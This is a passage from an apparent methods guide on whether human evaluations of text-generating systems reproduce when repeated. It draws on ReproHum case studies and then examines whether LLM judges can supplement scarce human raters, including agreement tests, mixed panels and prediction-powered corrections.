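Scheduling the shared texts first also helps. If agreement is poor, researchers can ask the raters why and clarify the instructions before spending the rest of the budget. They should then discard the early scores, because the raters gave them under different instructions.

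## Do human evaluations give the same result when repeated?

When researchers repeat a human evaluation with the same texts and new raters, the average scores usually change, and systems with similar scores often switch order. Large differences between systems reappear more often, though not always. Most published evaluations are never repeated, because the papers leave out details that a second team would need.

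### What counts as the same result

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) calls a study *repeatable* if another team can run it again with the same design, and *reproducible* if doing so gives the same results or conclusions. To repeat the ESALE evaluation, a second team would have ten new programmers score the same 300 summaries from 0 to 4 on the same four criteria.

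A team could also test the same claim with a different design, for example by showing programmers new code and asking which of two summaries they prefer. If ESALE won again, the result would support the claim more strongly than an exact repeat would, because an exact repeat can reproduce a fault in the original design, such as a reference comment that misleads every panel. If ESALE lost, it would be hard to tell whether the raters, the code or the question had caused the different result.

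Researchers measure closeness in three main ways. The first is a *coefficient of variation*, which shows how much the scores themselves changed. The usual version, CV*, corrects for small numbers of studies. For two studies, it is almost exactly the gap between their scores as a percentage of their average, with both scores measured from the bottom of the scale. In one evaluation, five raters scored a system that writes questions about children's stories at 4.71 for readability on a scale from 1 to 5, and five new raters scored it at 3.85. Measured from the bottom of the scale, these scores are 3.71 and 2.85, so the gap of 0.86 is 26% of their average, 3.28. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor.

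The second measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both studies put the systems in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The third is the share of system pairs that both studies put in the same order.

CV* can give a different verdict from the other two. Suppose two teams repeated ESALE's Java comparison and got these invented scores:

| Study | UniXcoder | ESALE | Average CV* | Same order as the original? |
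|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.76 | 2.92 | | |
| First repeat | 2.26 | 2.42 | 19 (medium) | yes |
| Second repeat | 2.90 | 2.80 | 5 (good) | no |

The second repeat has the better CV* but reverses the conclusion. CV* also depends on the average score. On ESALE's scale, a shift of 0.4 points gives a CV* of about 11 if the scores average 3.6 and about 40 if they average 1.

van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum*, argue that the order matters most, because people read evaluations mainly to learn which system is better. That is reasonable for a claim like ESALE's. A claim that summaries are "nearly perfect" also needs the scores to hold.

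### Why most studies are hard to repeat

In the ReproHum project, laboratories in many countries repeat published human evaluations of text-generating systems. To choose studies, Belz and colleagues searched two leading outlets for language research and found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They removed papers without a new human evaluation, and a few whose evaluations would cost more than about $2,000, take a long time or need specialists such as doctors, which left 116.

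Only about 5% of the papers gave enough public information to repeat their human evaluations. The researchers then wrote to the authors, up to three times, and got the information they needed for 20 papers, which contained 28 experiments. To check the 5% figure, they drew 20 other papers at random and found that one (5%) had published both the texts that raters saw and the form they filled in.

The next table shows how many experiments gave each detail clearly:

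| Detail | Public information only (26 experiments) | With the authors' help (28 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of texts | 22 | 26 |
| Total number of raters | 14 | 23 |
| Raters per text | 19 | 28 |
| Texts per rater | 13 | 24 |
| Definitions of the criteria | 5 | 25 |
| Instructions or worked examples | 3 | 23 |
| Whether raters had training | 1 | 24 |

The two columns cover different papers, and the second includes only papers whose authors replied, so the difference between them overstates how much emailing authors helps. Some papers may not mention training because there was none, but a team repeating the evaluation can't know that.

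Only 6 of the 49 crowdsourced summarization studies that Steen and Markert surveyed described their design in full, compared with 20 of the 46 other studies.

Even when Belz and colleagues had complete information about an experiment, they sometimes found reporting mistakes, errors in the scripts that processed scores, and researchers who had intervened by hand while the experiment was running.

### Repeats of summary evaluations

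ReproHum's laboratories reported their results at ReproNLP, a yearly event that ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers expect the 2025 event to be the last. They usually assigned each experiment to two laboratories, which did not discuss it with each other. Each laboratory recruited new raters to score the original texts, usually on a single criterion.

One experiment concerned summaries of meetings. In every run, four raters scored the informativeness of ten summaries per system from 1 to 5. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, give these averages:

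| System | Original | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 4.70 | 2.40 | 4.60 |
| HMNet | 3.52 | 2.20 | 2.68 |
| PGN, version DALL | 3.33 | 2.52 | 1.85 |
| PGN, version DKE | 3.20 | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| PGN, version DRD | 3.15 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| PGN, version DTS | 3.05 | 2.27 | 1.85 |
| PGN, basic version | 2.92 | 2.18 | 1.53 |

The first repeat kept the order of 12 of the 21 pairs of systems, about as many as expected by chance, and its raters scored two systems above the reference summaries. The second repeat kept the order of 18 pairs, although its raters scored all the automatic systems much lower than in the original evaluation. The three pairs that changed all involved version DALL, which had originally led the other three improved versions by only 0.13 to 0.28 points.

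Another experiment compared two systems, MemSum and NeuSum, that summarize long documents by extracting sentences. In each run, four raters ranked the two summaries of each document 1 and 2, so a lower average is better. MemSum led by 0.19 in the original experiment (1.38 against 1.57) and by 0.06 in the first repeat, but NeuSum led by 0.03 in the second. With only four raters, a lead as small as the original 0.19 can easily disappear when the experiment is repeated.

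Small gaps between systems' scores can survive when an evaluation is repeated, however. In a study of summaries written in a different language from their source, seven raters picked the best and worst of four summaries for each of 60 sources. A system's score was the share of times raters picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. The four systems originally scored 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18, and with seven new raters they scored 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19. This was the closest match between original and repeated scores for any human evaluation in the ReproNLP events.

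The last of these studies used three raters to score summaries of Chinese customer-service conversations from 0 to 2. Average CV* was between 2.8 and 9.9 on all three criteria, which counts as good. Yet Belz and Thomson (2023) report in *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that one of the two laboratories could not confirm that the new method made summaries more fluent or less repetitive. For repetition in summaries of the service agent's side, no system's CV* exceeded 6, but scores from the first repeat study correlated at only 0.49 with the original scores. The systems' scores were so close that small shifts changed their order.

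### Lower scores in the same order

Two laboratories repeated a study of computer-written definitions of scientific terms. In the original study, two raters scored 300 definitions for fluency from 1 to 4. Each laboratory hired two new raters, and two members of van Miltenburg's team then scored the same definitions. The fourth column of scores comes from *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024).

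| System | Original | van Miltenburg, hired raters | van Miltenburg, team members | Li, hired raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.62 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 1.81 |

All four panels ranked the systems in the same order, and SVM scored significantly higher than each of the others every time, though the panels' scores differed by up to 0.8 points. The original claim that SVM's definitions were close to "very" fluent held for two of the three new panels. Van Miltenburg and colleagues described those panels' scores, 3.12 and 3.62, in the same way, but Li and colleagues, whose raters gave 3.02, could not confirm the claim.

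The original study had relied on examples instead of a definition of fluency. Neither laboratory could obtain those examples, so raters made up their own rules. One system had defined "etchplain" as "See etchplain". One rater marked this down as cheating, while others accepted it as fluent. One of the raters hired by Li and colleagues counted factual accuracy as part of fluency.

Vague criteria also affect counts. In a study of six systems that turn data into sentences, the two authors had counted redundancies, meaning repeated information, in 600 texts. They had no written guidelines. Klubička and Kelleher (2024), in *ReproHum #1018-09*, gave the same texts to two new raters with a one-line definition:

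| System | Original count | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 79 | 156 |
| One stage, filtered | 41 | 84 |
| Two stages | 1 | 11 |
| Two stages, filtered | 0 | 10 |
| Three stages | 0 | 13 |
| Three stages, filtered | 0 | 9 |

The new raters counted about twice as many redundancies, but the one-stage systems were still far worse than the rest. Both raters were stricter than the authors, so one unusual rater does not explain the difference. One of them recalled counting "fast food food" as a repetition. The average CV* was very poor at 150, partly because CV* reaches its maximum for two studies, 199.4, whenever one count is zero and the other is not.

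Even a large gap between systems can disappear when new raters repeat the evaluation. In another part of the definitions study, two raters checked 300 definitions for factual errors. Both raters found an error in 16% of SVM's definitions, 33% of GeDi's and 67% of DExperts'. Two new raters got 57%, 51% and 54%, so the gap of 51 percentage points between SVM and DExperts disappeared, and SVM went from best to worst. Fluency ratings can vary with taste, but checking facts takes work and knowledge, and raters may differ greatly in how carefully they do it.

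### The worst system becomes the best

The most striking reversal involved far more people. The original study used 206 crowd workers to compare reports of basketball games, written by people and by four systems. One system simply filled in templates. Workers saw two reports of the same game and chose the better one on a single criterion. A system's score could run from −100, if it lost every comparison, to 100. van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023), in *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*, repeated the study with 216 workers, while another laboratory did so with 262. The table shows the template system's scores:

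| Criterion | Original (206 workers) | Other laboratory (262) | van Miltenburg (216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | −62 | −23 | 17 |
| Coherence | −53 | −20 | 25 |
| Avoiding repetition | −37 | −6 | 44 |

On every criterion, the template system came last in the original evaluation but first in the van Miltenburg repeat. The other laboratory's ranking was close to the original's, though its scores were nearer to zero.

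Nobody has explained the reversal. Agreement in the van Miltenburg repeat was very low, with alpha between 0.04 and 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original. Careless answers would explain agreement near zero, but not the template system's significant win on avoiding repetition. The rules for excluding workers don't explain the reversal either. Workers who found a template report more coherent than a human one could not join later batches, which should have lowered the template system's scores. A similar check may have lowered its coherence score in the original, but it also came last on grammaticality, which had no such check.

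The study had more than 200 workers but only 600 judgements per criterion, which left 60 for each pair of systems, covering 20 games. Van Miltenburg and colleagues estimated that the original had a power of 0.64 to detect a medium-sized difference. If such a difference existed, the original and an identical repeat would both find it only 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64). They cite advice that a repeat should be 2.5 times as large as the original, but ReproHum asked them to keep the original size. A failed repeat of that size therefore casts doubt on both studies without showing which one is wrong.

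### How much does the number of raters explain?

In the ReproNLP experiments from 2023 to 2025, scores were usually steadier when there were more raters. Belz and colleagues report that CV* stayed below 23 in 13 of the 14 cases with seven or more raters. In the same data, eight of the 11 criteria scored by two to six people had a CV* above 25. The other three all came from the customer-service study.

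Repeating an evaluation with a small panel can give a different result. In one study, three raters ranked a human-written explanation for fact-checks against two automatic ones. Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated the study with three new raters in *ReproHum #0087-01* and got the same overall order, although one rater preferred an automatic explanation. When a second laboratory repeated it, also with three raters, the human explanation came last. Loakman and Lin think the small panels probably account for the variation between the original study and theirs.

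The effect of panel size is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because large panels usually did simpler work, such as choosing between two texts. Experiments that asked for comparisons had an average CV* of 16, against 23 for direct scores. Evaluations that demanded more thought tended to be less reproducible, whatever the panel's size. CV* also measures variation in scores, not rankings, so it can miss a reversal between two close systems.

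By a rough calculation, if new volunteers read new snippets, UniXcoder would score higher than ESALE on Java about one time in five. ESALE's lead over UniXcoder was 0.16, with a standard error of 0.129 under the illustrative values from the previous section. A repeat would have an error of the same size, so the difference between the original and repeated leads would have a standard deviation of 0.129 × √2, or 0.18. SiT would score higher than ESALE less than one time in a hundred, because ESALE's lead over SiT was 0.44.

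### What a report needs to contain

The repeats show which details a second team needs most:

| Detail | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Total raters, and their background and training | Li and colleagues could not train their raters as the original study had, because the paper did not describe the training. |
| Who rated what | Loakman and Lin found in the raw data that some original raters had assessed about 80 items and others only 39. |
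| Instructions and definitions | Raters in the definitions study disagreed about what fluency meant. |
| Exclusions and checks | The customer-service study kept only the "most experienced" rater's scores for ten conversations. Nobody could tell what that meant, and rankings changed depending on whose scores the repeating teams kept. |
| Raw individual scores | van Miltenburg and colleagues could not check the original fluency statistics for errors. |

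Researchers should also publish the texts exactly as raters saw them, and the scripts that turned ratings into results. In a study of computer-generated speech, the results of a repeat with 157 listeners did not correlate with the original results (0.001). When the organisers swapped the names of the two underlying speech systems, the correlation rose to 0.99. Somebody had probably mixed up the audio files, but the organisers could not confirm this from the surviving records.

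Each ReproHum laboratory fills in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a standard form now in version 3.0. It records, among other things, the number of raters, the possible scores, whether raters score texts directly or compare them, and whether they judge a text alone or against its source. Researchers can use these records to look for patterns across studies, as in the comparison of large and small panels above. A completed form does not replace the evaluation materials. Van der Lee and colleagues also recommend clear definitions and instructions for raters.

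For ESALE, Fang and colleagues report the number of volunteers, how they divided the snippets, the scale and the criteria, but their results tables give only averages and standard deviations. With each volunteer's scores, another team could measure how much preferences varied and work out how many volunteers a repeat would need.

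## Can AI raters make up for a shortage of human raters?

AI raters can reduce the number of texts people must score, but they can't make three people's preferences representative of readers in general. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early argument for AI raters, pointed out that collecting human preferences is costly and laborious. Researchers now use AI raters to replace people, to add a member to a human panel, or to score every text while people score a small sample used to correct the AI's average.

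### AI raters as raters

AI raters differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 below. On 1,400 English essays, the AI raters' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while those of the two trained people who scored each essay differed by 1% or less. The range of averages is usually wider for 11 raters than for two, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large among the AI raters.

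All 12 models' scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, so a researcher who chose an AI rater by correlation would not notice that some models score more severely than others. These differences in severity cancel out when one AI rater scores every system's texts, but not when a researcher compares new scores with those from an older version of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave essays an average score 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The same proportional shift on the ESALE study's scale would be about 0.5 points, three times ESALE's lead over UniXcoder on the Java data.

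AI raters are much better at reproducing their own scores. Nine of the 12 models reached a reliability of at least 0.8 with a single scoring, meaning that a second attempt by the same model would give similar scores. Averaging several attempts makes the score steadier but does not remove the model's bias.

Sachdeva and Boudol used the Rasch model to compare nine AI raters with people on how hateful social media comments were. All nine were more severe than the median person, giving ratings on the hateful side more readily. Their severity also depended on the group that a comment targeted, which resembles a human rater's personal preference for one system. For the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the steps between answers were not in a sensible order from mild to extreme. Yet the AI raters agreed well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.76.

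AI raters can also be severe with generated summaries, which neither study used. In *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six AI models gave 700 SummEval summaries an average score of 3.94 out of 5, compared with 4.29 for the human ratings.

### Agreement with people on summaries

The closest evidence to the ESALE study comes from Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They collected 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, some by the original developers and some by five AI models. Three people scored each summary from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and the same five models scored them too. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the people, and between the best AI rater, GPT-4-turbo, and the people's median score:

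| Criterion | People, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Java | People, Python | GPT-4-turbo, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on the content of Python summaries almost as closely as people agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours the AI rater, because a median of three scores is steadier than one person's score. The other four models did much worse. GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 0.18 and 0.17 on content, and the three smaller models were around zero or below.

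Models newer than GPT-4-turbo can still misapply a criterion. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored SummEval summaries. The models' alpha with the experts' median was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. This may be partly because the instructions told the models to look for formatting problems, and all the SummEval summaries are in lower case.

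Haldar and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' ratings from activity inside each AI model just before it gave its score. For fluency, the predictions reached an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. In most other cases, they also agreed with the experts better than the AI models' own scores did, so some of the disagreement arises when the AI turns its internal assessment into a number. This method doesn't solve a shortage of raters, because the training used 1,280 summaries that experts had already rated. Those summaries also came from the same systems and articles as the test summaries, so the statistical model may partly have learned to recognize the systems.

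### Testing whether an AI can replace a person

Even a perfect rater would not agree perfectly with a noisy panel, so Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare the AI with individual people in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They leave out one human rater at a time and test whether that person or the AI agrees more closely with the remaining raters.

Suppose three volunteers score a summary 2, 3 and 4, and the AI gives it a 4. The researchers leave out the first volunteer and compare that volunteer's 2 and the AI's 4 with the remaining scores, 3 and 4. The AI's score is closer, so the AI wins on this summary. The researchers repeat this for 50 to 100 texts, then use a significance test to check whether the AI does at least nearly as well as that volunteer. They allow the AI a larger shortfall when the raters are experts, because experts cost more. The AI passes if it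 succeeds against at least half of the raters.

None of the six models in the study passed on SummEval with instructions alone, but two passed when the prompt also included four scored examples. Most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. Calderon and colleagues warn that some models may have seen SummEval's ratings in training, since the dataset is public.

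*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that works even if different people rate different texts. It takes three human ratings per text, replaces one with the AI's, and checks how much alpha falls. The AI passes if the fall is reliably smaller than a tenth of the human raters' disagreement, which is 1 minus their alpha. On SummEval, the human raters' alpha was 0.60, so the fall had to be reliably smaller than 0.04. Substituting Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while substituting GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54.

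Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 AI models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) if each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness. Results varied so much between tasks that passing on one is little evidence that a model will pass on another.

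On one image dataset with known right answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Both tests measure how well an AI matches a panel, including the panel's mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numeric scores, the ideal AI rater under their test gives the panel's mean. An AI that overlooks the same wrong word as most of the volunteers will therefore look better than one that catches it. The choice of panel matters too, since the AI raters in Narayanan's study agreed much more with SummEval's experts than with its crowd workers.

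### Adding AI raters to a human panel

An AI rater can improve a panel most when its mistakes differ from the human raters'. In the earlier example, five people's errors each have a standard deviation of 0.8 and correlate at 0.3. The standard error of their average is 0.53, and adding a sixth person lowers it only to 0.52. Adding an AI rater instead, with errors of the same size that correlate at 0.1 with the people's, would lower it to 0.48. If the AI's errors correlated at 0.3 with the people's, it would help no more than the sixth person.

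The AI rater also has its own preferences. If it favours one system by 0.6 points, adding it to a panel of five people shifts that system's lead by 0.1. This is a particular concern when one of the systems is built from the AI rater's own model. In the code-writing part of their study, Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code more than other models' code, though the effect was negligible.

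Several AI raters add less than their number suggests. In Kohli's study, a panel of nine AI models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though a researcher would need the right answers to know which model was best.

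Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (about 0.39) than between models from the same company (about 0.44). When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so the correlations may differ for scored summaries.

Letting AI raters discuss their scores can make them agree less with human raters. Song and colleagues told one AI rater to be strict and another to be lenient, and let them revise their scores after reading each other's reasons. On SummEval, the average of their final scores correlated at 0.41 with the human ratings, compared with 0.46 for a single AI rater. Two AI raters with the same neutral instructions reached 0.45, so the discussion itself made little difference.

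If researchers average nine AI scores and five human scores equally, the AI scores carry 64% of the weight. Researchers can limit this by averaging the AI scores first and counting that average as one rater's score.

### Correcting AI scores with a few human ones

Researchers can also let the AI score everything and measure its error on a sample that people have scored. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the quality of the AI. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula for an average:

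corrected average = average AI score over N texts + average of (human score − AI score) over n other texts

The same formula works for one system's lead over another. Suppose an AI rater scores ESALE's and UniXcoder's summaries of 1,000 snippets, and ESALE leads by 0.30. On another 50 snippets, ESALE leads by 0.14 in volunteers' scores and by 0.26 in the AI's. The AI overstates ESALE's lead by 0.12 on those 50, so the corrected lead is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

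The correction removes the AI's average bias, but the size of the bias is itself an estimate from 50 snippets:

variance of the corrected lead = variance of the AI's leads / N + variance of (human lead − AI lead) / n

If the AI's leads track the human leads closely from snippet to snippet, the second variance is small and the AI scores help. If they don't, the correction adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the AI scores less weight when they predict the human scores poorly. The table shows the standard error of ESALE's lead under both methods, assuming that leads on single snippets have a standard deviation of 0.9 for people and 0.8 for the AI:

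| Correlation between human and AI leads | 50 human-scored snippets alone | Original correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.127 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.127 | 0.145 | 0.122 |

If the AI's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, about the level that Sunkavalli found for essays, its scores on 1,000 snippets make 50 human scores as informative as about 66. At a correlation of 0.8, the 50 are as informative as about 128. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when the AI rater is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human scores needed by more than half. The gain at 0.8 is larger than that, so it would need a rater more capable than the model.

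An AI that agrees with people most of the time may still barely reduce the number of human answers needed for yes-or-no questions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for this case. Suppose people would label 70% of a system's summaries faithful, the AI labels 80% faithful, and the two disagree on 20%. With 100 human answers and 1,000 AI answers, the original correction gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 human answers alone. If the two disagreed on only 10%, the standard error would be 3.3 points.

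*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applied the weighted method to comparisons of AI models, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapted the original method to search rankings and tested it in a live product. All these methods treat the human scores as the truth. If three volunteers score the 50 snippets and their preferences between systems vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.215 without the AI and 0.19 with an AI whose leads have a correlation of 0.8 with theirs. Sharing the same 50 snippets among ten volunteers lowers it to 0.16 without any AI. For a study with too few people, recruiting more people helps more than adding thousands of AI scores.

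Correcting an AI rater's average also does not make its individual scores reliable. In Sunkavalli's study, adjusting each AI rater to 10 human-scored essays reduced its typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passing. After adjustment with 100 essays, that share fell to 10%, but the model passed another 16% of essays that had failing human scores.

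### When a small human sample is enough

A few dozen human scores are enough to estimate an AI rater's severity. Re-scoring 20 essays with both versions of a model was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts with at least three human ratings each are often enough to test whether an AI can replace one member of a panel. They advise against running the test if the human raters' alpha is below 0.2, because an AI that answers at random can pass when people barely agree.

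Such a sample is too small to show whether the AI scores one of two similar systems slightly too high relative to human raters. In the example above, when the correlation is 0.5, the difference between the human and AI leads on a snippet has a standard deviation of about 0.85. Detecting an AI bias of 0.16, the size of ESALE's lead, would take roughly 220 human-scored snippets for 80% power. With 50, the researchers would usually miss it. So they should report the corrected lead with its full uncertainty instead of trusting the AI's scores whenever a test finds no bias.

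Checking whether the AI catches rare faults also takes a larger sample. If 5% of summaries contain a false statement, 100 summaries will include about five, too few to tell whether the AI catches most of them or only half. The sample also needs to resemble the texts that the AI will score. In the dental coaching study, for example, a human-rated sample without any cut-off answers could not have shown how the AI raters treat them.

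In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI that shared the view of most raters usually passed the test even though it did not represent a minority who judged the texts differently. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which takes at least three ratings per text from every group.

Collecting more ordinary human scores won't reveal a mistake that people and the AI both make, but researchers can test an AI rater with planted errors, just as they can test a human one.
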